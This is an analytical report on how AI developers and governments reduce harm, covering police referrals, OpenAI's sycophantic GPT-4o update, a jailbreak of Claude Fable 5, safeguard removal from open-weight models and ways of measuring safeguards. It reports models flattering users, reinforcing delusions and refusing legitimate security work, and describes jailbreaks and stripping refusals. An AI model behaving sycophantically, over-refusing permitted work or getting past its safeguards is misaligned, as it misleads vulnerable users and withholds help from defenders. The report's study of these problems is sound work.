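The main argument for reporting users to the police at a lower threshold is that a death is irreversible, while most unnecessary police inquiries do far less harm. The developer may also be the only one that knows about the threat. However, people discuss violence for many reasons, such as writing fiction, asking about the news or expressing anger they will never act on. OpenAI says it avoids excessive referrals partly because a police visit can be distressing.

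Futurism reports two further objections that readers and commentators raised against OpenAI's referrals to the police. Armed officers without suitable training may make a mental health crisis worse, and someone could impersonate an enemy and type threats into ChatGPT to have the police raid that person's home. People in distress might also stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect to be reported. In an earlier statement quoted in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*, OpenAI said it didn't refer cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for privacy.

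An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year with worrying talk of violence, and 20 of these users will go on to attack someone. With a strict threshold, the company refers 200 people to the police, including 8 of the 20. With a looser one, it refers 2,000, including 16. The looser threshold catches 8 more attackers but also refers 1,792 more people who would never have attacked anyone, or 224 for each additional attacker.

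Whether this is acceptable depends largely on what the police do with the information. A discreet check on whether someone owns a gun does much less harm than an armed raid. It also depends on whether the police can stop the attackers they hear about. British Columbia asserts in its lawsuit against OpenAI that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy", according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. This is possible, but nobody has shown what the police would have done. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports the inquest will also examine how the attacker got her weapons and whether public services failed.

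In at least one reported case, a referral did lead to action before an attack. According to bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian report based on the German newspaper Bild, a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he intended to kidnap and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's systems flagged the messages, an employee reviewed them, and the company informed the FBI. A court sentenced the man to eight years of probation and banned him from contacting the woman or owning guns.

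OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline. Without knowing how many referrals concerned a real threat, outsiders can't tell whether the threshold for referral is now too high or too low. OpenAI plans to start publishing regular reports in early 2027.

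More evidence about Tumbler Ridge may come from the courts. Victims and their families have filed more than three dozen lawsuits, and OpenAI denies their allegations. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company is also contesting an order to give British Columbia's privacy commissioner documents about the attacker's use of its products.

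Canadian lawmakers have not settled on a threshold either. In February, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) argued for bringing chatbots under a planned law on harmful online content. The law professor Michael Geist disagreed in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (Geist, 2026). In June, the government introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot services to be open about their reporting thresholds in a crisis, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*. That would let the public compare companies, but it would not set the common minimum that Eby wants.

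### Changing the service for everyone

Developers can also respond to a single case by changing the answers every user gets. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks and the weapons used in them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that these limits will apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking, even if the information is available online. The company doesn't have to work out which users are dangerous, but a historian or journalist gets the same less detailed answer as a potential attacker.

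The quickest change of this kind is to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. It needs no training, so the developer can make it within hours and withdraw it just as easily. Retraining can change a model's behaviour more thoroughly, but it takes longer and can introduce new faults, as OpenAI found with an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users were using in early 2025.

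### The update that flattered users

OpenAI released the GPT‑4o update on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

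The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward *R* combines a main score *m* and a user rating *u*, and *w* is the weight of the main score:

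*R = w × m + (1 − w) × u*

The scores and weights below are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its own.

| Answer | Main score | User rating | Reward if *w* = 0.8 | Reward if *w* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

Given the same two answers, training favours the honest one when the main score has the higher weight and the flattering one when it has the lower weight.

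OpenAI's tests did not catch the fault. Results from the automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but most of their concern was about its tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update.

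The A/B test was poor protection against this fault. It measured whether users liked the answers, and users can like answers because they are flattering. User ratings had also shaped the training, so the test was likely to miss the same faults the training had missed.

By Sunday 27 April, after two days of watching how people used the model, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. The reversal was complete about five days after the release began. OpenAI could do this quickly because it still had the earlier version and controlled the service. Users also lost the update's improvements, such as its more recent data.

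OpenAI then changed its release process. It said it would treat problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It added tests for sycophancy and planned a trial phase for some updates, in which volunteers would give feedback before release. The company also promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle.

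The new rule gives human judgement more weight, but a tester's vague concern will sometimes delay a harmless update. That seems reasonable for a product that hundreds of millions of people use, many of them for personal advice. A few days' delay does them little harm, and restoring an old model can't reverse all the harm from bad advice.

### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

OpenAI withdrew its update voluntarily, but a government can also force a developer to act. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were needed.

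The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company shut off both models for everyone that evening, largely because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately. Its other models remained available.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that less capable models, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration.

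If this is right, the suspension did little to stop the activity in the report, because anyone could use another model that was still available. But Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion. The government may also have worried that the same technique would give users access to more dangerous abilities. Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, later told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that no other departments had conducted a review and that the law didn't require one.

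Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It argues that if every model with one narrow jailbreak were recalled, leading developers would essentially have to stop all new releases. The argument has some force, and to act consistently, a government needs a way to distinguish a minor jailbreak from a serious one.

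Anthropic has proposed four criteria, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others:

- how much more someone can do with the jailbreak than with existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily others can find or obtain it

By Anthropic's account, the technique in the Amazon report would score low on at least the first of these. The scores would be more convincing if an independent body assigned them.

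The order's legal basis was also uncertain. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, treating access to a model over the internet as an export is new. The Commerce Department had said in three earlier opinions that remote access to software was not an export if the underlying technology was not transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

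The government relaxed the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, it allowed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the government that it would look for and address security risks, work with officials on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's letter as described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

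The suspension left defenders who had just received Mythos 5 without it for two weeks or more. The fix, a new classifier, flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Outside the United States, the episode raised doubts about relying on American models, and some European politicians described the US government's power to cut off access as a "kill switch".

### Retiring a model

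Retiring a model, unlike suspending it, is usually permanent. Developers often do it because they have a newer model and don't want to keep running both. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users complained that they missed the old model's warmth, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It removed the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

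The complaints show that a model with better test scores doesn't necessarily replace what people valued in the old one, but they aren't enough to tell how many users felt a serious loss or whether their attachment had been good for them. Whether the attachment was good is especially hard to judge with GPT-4o, because some of the warmth people missed may have been related to the sycophancy that OpenAI had tried to remove.

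When a model is withdrawn, businesses have to retest their instructions and filters on the next one. Advance notice gives them time to do this, but a sudden suspension does not.

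## What protection remains when anyone can download the model?

OpenAI could undo its flattering GPT-4o update because it controlled the service. But it can't change or delete downloaded copies of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people were downloading the larger model more than 3 million times a month.

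### What the developer gives up

A developer can publish a filter along with the weights, but users who run the model on their own machines can leave it out. Their conversations never reach the developer, so it can't monitor them, and it has no accounts to ban. People with modest skill can also remove a model's trained refusals, and they have done so with thousands of text models.

A licence can forbid harmful uses, but the developer has few ways to enforce it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes in breach of their licence. The EU's code of practice acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor and instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model.

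Some control passes from the developer to those who host the model. Websites that distribute models can remove dangerous versions, although Casper and colleagues note that platforms such as Hugging Face can struggle to find them reliably. Companies that run open models for customers can filter requests and ban users, much as the developer could.

The larger the model, the more people need such a company to run it. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips (Commey, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, 2026). Meta's Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and runs on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card (The Indian Express, *Meta launches Muse Glimmer*, 2026), so its users need no host once they have downloaded it.

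Society's defences still work whichever model an attacker uses. Software companies can repair flaws, and DNA suppliers can check orders for dangerous sequences. But the developer has to build its protection into the weights before publishing them, so it needs to know what the model can do once someone removes the safeguards.

### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They estimate dangerous ability by multiplying two scores:

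*dangerous ability = accuracy × compliance*

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP, the set of harmless multiple-choice questions that researchers also use to test data filtering. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. A model that always refuses scores 0, however high its accuracy. A model that always complies but guesses at random on WMDP scores about 0.25, because each question has four options.

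The researchers tested five models from Meta's Llama 3 family. Most complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests with their safeguards in place, but the models complied with up to 95% once the safeguards were removed. The last row of the table applies the 95% rate to both the smallest and largest models to show how much difference the models' knowledge could make.

| | 1 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
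|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on biology questions | About 55% | About 85% |
| Dangerous ability with safeguards | Below 0.05 | Below 0.05 |
| Dangerous ability at 95% compliance | 0.52 | 0.81 |

The two models look equally harmless with safeguards, although the larger one has far more knowledge. A developer that tests only the version it plans to publish would therefore miss most of the increase in danger. The 70-billion-parameter model was the exception, because it complied with harmful requests more often than the others even with its safeguards.

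The estimate probably exaggerates what the smallest model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on these biology questions. Counting only accuracy above that level leaves 9 percentage points for the smallest model and 39 for the largest, so danger may grow more steeply with size than the table suggests. The researchers found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, but results from two older families aren't enough to establish a general rule.

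As with unlearning, users can weaken safeguards by accident when they train a model on their own data, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often miss the change. Researchers who try to make safeguards harder to remove often report that theirs withstand thousands of steps of further training. But according to Casper and colleagues, the best have lasted only several hundred steps when other teams attacked them.

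### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI made dangerous versions of it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, suitable data and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

The researchers first trained a copy of the larger model to stop refusing, then trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

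OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions the test was meant to answer. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On tests from SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3 at hacking, and none of the models could complete a simulated network attack without hints.

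OpenAI had rated o3 below High in both fields. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High either, even after the extra training. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This procedure reveals much more than a refusal rate does, but OpenAI was judging its own product. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more data or better tools might have drawn out more ability. Their comparison with other open models was cautious in one respect, since they gave the extra training only to gpt-oss, which made it look relatively more dangerous.

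The second question also has a weakness. If ten developers, one after another, each publish a model that scores 3 points higher than the last, no single release advances the field by much, but together they raise the score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues therefore say that developers should also consider how dangerous a model is in absolute terms.

Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families released between January and October 2025. Only OpenAI reported testing deliberately altered versions of its models, and none reported training its models to resist alteration. Some developers may have done this work without publishing it. In August 2026, Meta said it had assessed Muse Glimmer under its own safety framework for open-weight models before release.

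### What two governments found in Kimi K3

Governments have also begun to test open models before the weights come out. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated Kimi K3's hacking ability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Moonshot opened its hosted service on 16 July 2026, the institutes published their first results on 23 July, and Moonshot released the weights on 27 July.

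ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the open model with the strongest hacking skills. But Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The other test simulated an attack on a company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

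One success in ten is weak evidence of the model's true success rate, which could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The test was also easier than most real attacks. The institutes gave the model initial access to a deliberately vulnerable network. Nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms did not count against the model. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

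The institutes switched off the filters on the American models to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. An unverified user may therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger closed model that blocks the request.

The institutes describe no extra training like that in OpenAI's worst-case test, so the scores are closer to a minimum than a maximum. An open model completed a simulated attack less than a year after every model in OpenAI's test had failed without hints, although the two sets of network tests are different.

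### What openness offers

Open models have benefits that a closed service can't fully match. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patients' data to the developer. The developer also can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. When Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 for 18 days, its customers had to stop using it, but a business with its own copy of an open model can keep using that copy.

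Cost matters most to smaller organisations. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that a ban on Chinese open models would most hurt British firms that can't afford the largest American developers' fees. Open models' lower prices also help attackers. Commey cites British government estimates that a long run of a simulated cyberattack, at advertised prices, would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

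Independent researchers need access to weights to study how a model works and how its safeguards fail. Outsiders could not have run the safety gap experiments on a closed model. Open weights also help defenders. After commercial models refused to help investigate the July attack, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 on its own machines to do so.

The total value of these benefits is uncertain. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open models and inferred possible benefits from research on open-source software and open science.

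### When removable safeguards are worth having

Commey uses a mathematical model to assess whether developers should include safeguards even though determined attackers can remove them. It compares four policies: keeping the AI model on a controlled service, giving it to selected defenders before the public, publishing the weights with safeguards, and publishing them with almost none.

Withholding a model delays only people who can't get a similar one elsewhere. Suppose a group obtains substitutes at an average rate of *λ* per year, and the model adds an amount *q* to what its members can do. Compared with withholding the model, immediate release then increases the group's expected ability after *t* years by:

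*q × e*<sup>−λt</sup>

In Commey's starting example, *λ* is 0.95 for well-resourced attackers, who might steal a model or use a foreign one, and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, release adds 0.39*q* for the well-resourced attackers and 0.50*q* for defenders. Safeguards matter mainly because of casual attackers, who gain almost the full *q* because they have few other options.

In a simplified version of the model, the value *V* of adding safeguards to an open release is:

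*V = (δm − βfd − b) / ρ + I*

Here *m* is the yearly harm from casual misuse and *δ* is the share of it that safeguards deter. Defenders have ability *d*, lose a share *f* of it to the safeguards, and prevent *β* units of harm with each unit of ability. The other benefits lost each year are *b*, and *ρ* discounts future years. *I* is the additional lasting harm from publishing without safeguards.

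The table uses Commey's starting values, with *β* set to 1 for simplicity, and then changes one value at a time. In every row, *d* is 1.5, *b* is 0.06, *ρ* is 0.35 and *I* is 0.14.

| Case | Misuse deterred (*δm*) | Defence lost (*βfd*) | Value of safeguards (*V*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.38 | 0.20 | +0.51 |
| Casual misuse is 0.20 instead of 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.20 | −0.23 |
| Safeguards deter 30% of it instead of 62% | 0.19 | 0.20 | −0.06 |
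| Defenders lose 30% of their ability instead of 13% | 0.38 | 0.45 | −0.22 |

The formula leaves out well-resourced attackers because Commey assumes they remove the safeguards anyway. Safeguards are still worth having in the first row because they deter enough casual misuse, but they stop being worthwhile once defenders lose about a quarter of their ability. Developers of open models therefore have a strong reason to avoid refusals that hinder security work.

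Commey's full model also compares the other policies. With the starting values, early access for defenders comes out slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Early access is useful only if defenders finish their protective work before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at an average rate of *μ* per year and attackers find substitutes at rate *λ*, the probability of success within a head start of *τ* years is:

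*P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e*<sup>−(μ+λ)τ</sup>*)*

With the starting values of 2.5 for *μ* and 0.95 for *λ*, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. If defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, it succeeds 11% of the time.

Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values. Open release with safeguards was best in 44% of them, early access for defenders in 31%, controlled access in 18% and release with almost no safeguards in 7%. These shares depend on which values Commey considered plausible, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, controlled access was best in 32% of combinations, almost as many as open release with safeguards.

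Assumptions about casual misuse and the everyday benefits of openness had a particularly large effect on the ranking. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of the combinations with the least casual misuse, but in 38% of those with the most. It did much worse when Commey assumed that openness has large everyday benefits. The size of these benefits affected the ranking at least as much as how quickly attackers could find a substitute.

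Nobody has measured most of these inputs, including how many people would attempt an attack only because a public model made it easy. A developer could more easily measure how often safeguards block legitimate security work, by testing them with defenders before publishing the weights.

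## How can anyone tell whether a measure reduced harm?

Most figures that developers publish about their safeguards describe what a model wrote, such as how often it refused. Better answers may protect people, but they don't prove that harm fell. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues still saw "important evidence gaps" about how well safeguards work in the real world. They attributed these gaps partly to the pace of development, which makes it hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions and collect systematic data.

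### Four levels of evidence

A safeguard can raise a model's test score, reduce bad answers in real use, reduce harmful acts by users, or reduce harm in the world. The table uses the example of a safeguard for suicidal users.

| Level | Example of success | Why the next level may not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | The model suggests a helpline in more simulated conversations | Real users write differently and may talk for much longer |
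| Answers in real use | Fewer users get a dangerous answer | Users may ignore a good answer or look for a bad one elsewhere |
| Users' acts | Fewer users harm themselves after a conversation | People who left the service may still harm themselves |
| Harm in the world | Fewer people are injured or die | |

A safeguard can also make the measured results look better by driving people away. If users with suicidal thoughts find the new answers cold and stop mentioning those thoughts, the developer will record fewer bad answers even though nobody is safer.

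### OpenAI's figures on users in crisis

OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures on mental health. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap. With about 800 million weekly users, the percentages equal roughly 1.2 million, 1.2 million and 560,000 people, respectively, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

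Such small shares are hard to measure. If 0.10% of users are suicidal, and a detector finds 80% of them but also flags 0.07% of everyone else, it will flag 0.15% of all users, almost half of them wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

OpenAI updated GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 clinicians. The company said the new version gave 65% to 80% fewer answers that didn't meet its written guidelines. It measured the change in three ways, and the results differed considerably.

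| Subject | Unwanted answers in real use, against GPT-5 of August 2025 | Unwanted answers in clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o | Acceptable answers in automated grading, August GPT-5 and new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% fewer | 39% fewer | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 52% fewer | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% fewer | 42% fewer | 50% → 97% |

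Converted to the same form as the other columns, the automated results amount to 89%, 61% and 94% fewer unwanted answers. The clinicians found the smallest improvement, even though they compared the new version with an older model. In OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, the company had already said that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor answers than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If that fall and the later 65% applied to the same conversations, the total fall since GPT-4o would be about 74%:

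1 − (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.74

The clinicians' lower figures don't contradict this, because the clinicians rated conversations that OpenAI had chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI warns that error rates on its hard tests don't represent ordinary use. But the headline figure of 65% to 80% depends on who graded the answers and which conversations they graded.

OpenAI also gave only the relative fall in bad answers in real use, not the rates before and after. A fall from 10% to 3.5% and one from 1% to 0.35% are both reductions of 65%. If each of the 1.2 million people with suicidal signs received one answer a week, the first would prevent 78,000 bad answers a week and the second 7,800.

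The clinicians agreed with one another on whether an answer was acceptable in 71% to 77% of cases. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. The usual correction is:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

If two clinicians agree 74% of the time and each accepts half of all answers, chance agreement is 50% and *κ*, which corrects for chance, is 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement. If each accepts 80% of answers, chance agreement is 68% and *κ* falls to 0.19. OpenAI didn't publish the acceptance rates needed to calculate *κ*, but described the agreement as fair. Even a perfect automated grader could therefore only reproduce a standard on which experts partly disagree.

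OpenAI's later updates mostly add test scores. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. In tests spanning several conversations, safe answers improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors about the user. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI had reported by October 2026 that its newer models followed its policies in about 99% of answers in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model.

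### What independent tests found

A test's results also depend on what the researchers count as a good answer. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) tested eight models with 16 scripted conversations about delusions. Each had 12 messages from an imaginary user, who gradually became more deluded and finally asked for help with something harmful. The user stated their intentions openly in half of the scripts and disguised them as ordinary requests in the other half. Another model, GPT-4o mini, judged whether each of the last six answers advised the user to seek support.

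The models did so in only 37% of those answers. In 51 of the 128 conversations (39.8%), they never did.

| Model | Average number of answers offering help, out of 6 | Conversations with no offer of help, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.56 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 3.75 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.75 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.69 | 11 |

GPT-5 offered help in 62.5% of these answers, far below the 91% that OpenAI reported for suicide and self-harm a month later. Both figures can be right, because Au Yeung and colleagues tested the model before the October update. Some of their scenarios also ended in financial ruin or isolation, where models offered help less often than for self-harm. They also marked an answer down if it didn't repeat the advice, while a clinician might accept listening first. The models offered help 1.55 times per conversation when the intent behind a request was hidden and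 2.89 times when it was open.

A much larger test in August 2026 supports OpenAI's claim that newer models answer better. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of models from eight developers. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newest models almost never encouraged suicide, but they still helped with creative writing when details suggested it was about the user's own suicide, and in a few cases they helped write farewell notes.

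Transluce made its simulated users more realistic by using anonymised data on how people use ChatGPT and Claude. It depended on the developers for access to that data, but published a template of its agreements with them. It could test the older models only through their programming interfaces, so it may have missed safeguards in the original chat applications.

Other results are less encouraging. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared generations of GPT models and found that the older GPT-4o scored highest for the safety of its advice. UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help* reports that Scale AI tested 25 models using 718 dialogues written by 19 clinicians and crisis counsellors. In about 35% of the test conversations, the models recognised the user's distress but offered no useful resources.

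### What users do with the answer

These tests don't measure what a person does after closing the chat window. A referral helps only if the user follows it, and many may not. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) surveyed 53 people who had used AI in a mental health crisis. About 60% said they were often or always likely to turn to a chatbot in a crisis, while helplines ranked fairly low. The survey included only people who already used AI, so it can't show what everyone else would do.

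Some evidence suggests that chatbots' referrals to crisis services work at least occasionally. According to UA.News, a representative of Crisis Text Line, an American counselling service, said that people had contacted it after learning about it from chatbots, but that the effectiveness of such referrals remained an open question. No one can work out the effect without knowing how many people saw a referral and how many would have contacted the service anyway.

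Studies that link a safeguard in a general-purpose chatbot to an outcome outside the conversation are hard to find, but such outcomes can be measured. *The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking* (Baldofski, Kohls and colleagues, 2023) examined whether young people who used a German crisis chat staffed by counsellors went on to seek other help. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a chatbot designed for therapy reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety. That trial tested a treatment, but a developer could measure the same symptoms to test a safeguard.

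### Designs that could show an effect

To know what a safeguard changed, a developer has to estimate what would have happened without it. The most reliable way is random assignment, in which chance decides who gets the safeguard. The groups should then be alike on average in every other respect. If a share *p*<sub>1</sub> of one group and *p*<sub>2</sub> of the other experience the outcome, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

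*n* = 7.85 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

Suppose a new message raises the share of at-risk users who contact a helpline from 2% to 2.5%. A trial would need about 14,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the outcome is death, and the safeguard lowers the rate from 100 to 80 per 100,000, the trial would need about 350,000 people in each group to have the same chance.

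ChatGPT has enough users for either trial, but learning what happened to them is harder because a chatbot company doesn't normally have hospital or death records. Linking these records to private conversations would require consent and strict privacy rules. Surveys are easier, but the people in the worst condition may be the least likely to reply. A trial can also miss an effect if people in the comparison group use the safeguard through another account.

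Random assignment would be unethical if it removed a protection that probably works. A developer should not withhold helpline details from half its suicidal users to compare death rates, or switch off a bioweapons filter for randomly chosen customers. A trial is easier to defend if experts don't know which of two versions is better and both groups keep the standard protection. For example, *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* describes a randomised trial of a brief online intervention that encourages people with severe suicidal thoughts to contact a Dutch helpline. The trial doesn't involve a language model, but a chatbot developer could test the wording of its referrals in a similar way.

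Testing with simulated users avoids the ethical problem. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbots with and without an instruction that the user was a teenager, keeping the other settings the same. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (2026) compared ChatGPT with parental controls on and off. These experiments can isolate a safeguard's effect on a chatbot's answers, but they can't measure whether it reduces harm to real teenagers.

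A developer that plans to give everyone a safeguard can introduce it to different groups at different times, ideally in a random order. If one region gets it in January, another in March and a third in May, and the outcome improves in each soon after its own start date, the improvements are unlikely to be a coincidence. The developer has to leave enough time between the dates for an effect to appear, and avoid other updates that follow the same schedule. Starting with the regions that have the most serious problems could give misleading results, since those regions may improve anyway. Even a short delay is hard to justify if the danger is urgent and the safeguard is known to work.

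Comparing the same service before and after a change is easier but gives much weaker evidence. Developers often introduce safeguards after an unusually bad period, and the figures would probably return closer to normal even if they did nothing. A new model, a news story or a different way of counting could also change the figures.

Reviews of ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, show how a detail such as the history of the test accounts can complicate a simple comparison. The child-safety organisation Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and concluded that some protections had got worse, according to the Los Angeles Times article *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). Its testers also discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour on more than a dozen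 new accounts. None of these sessions triggered an alert to the linked parent account, but accounts with longer histories triggered four.

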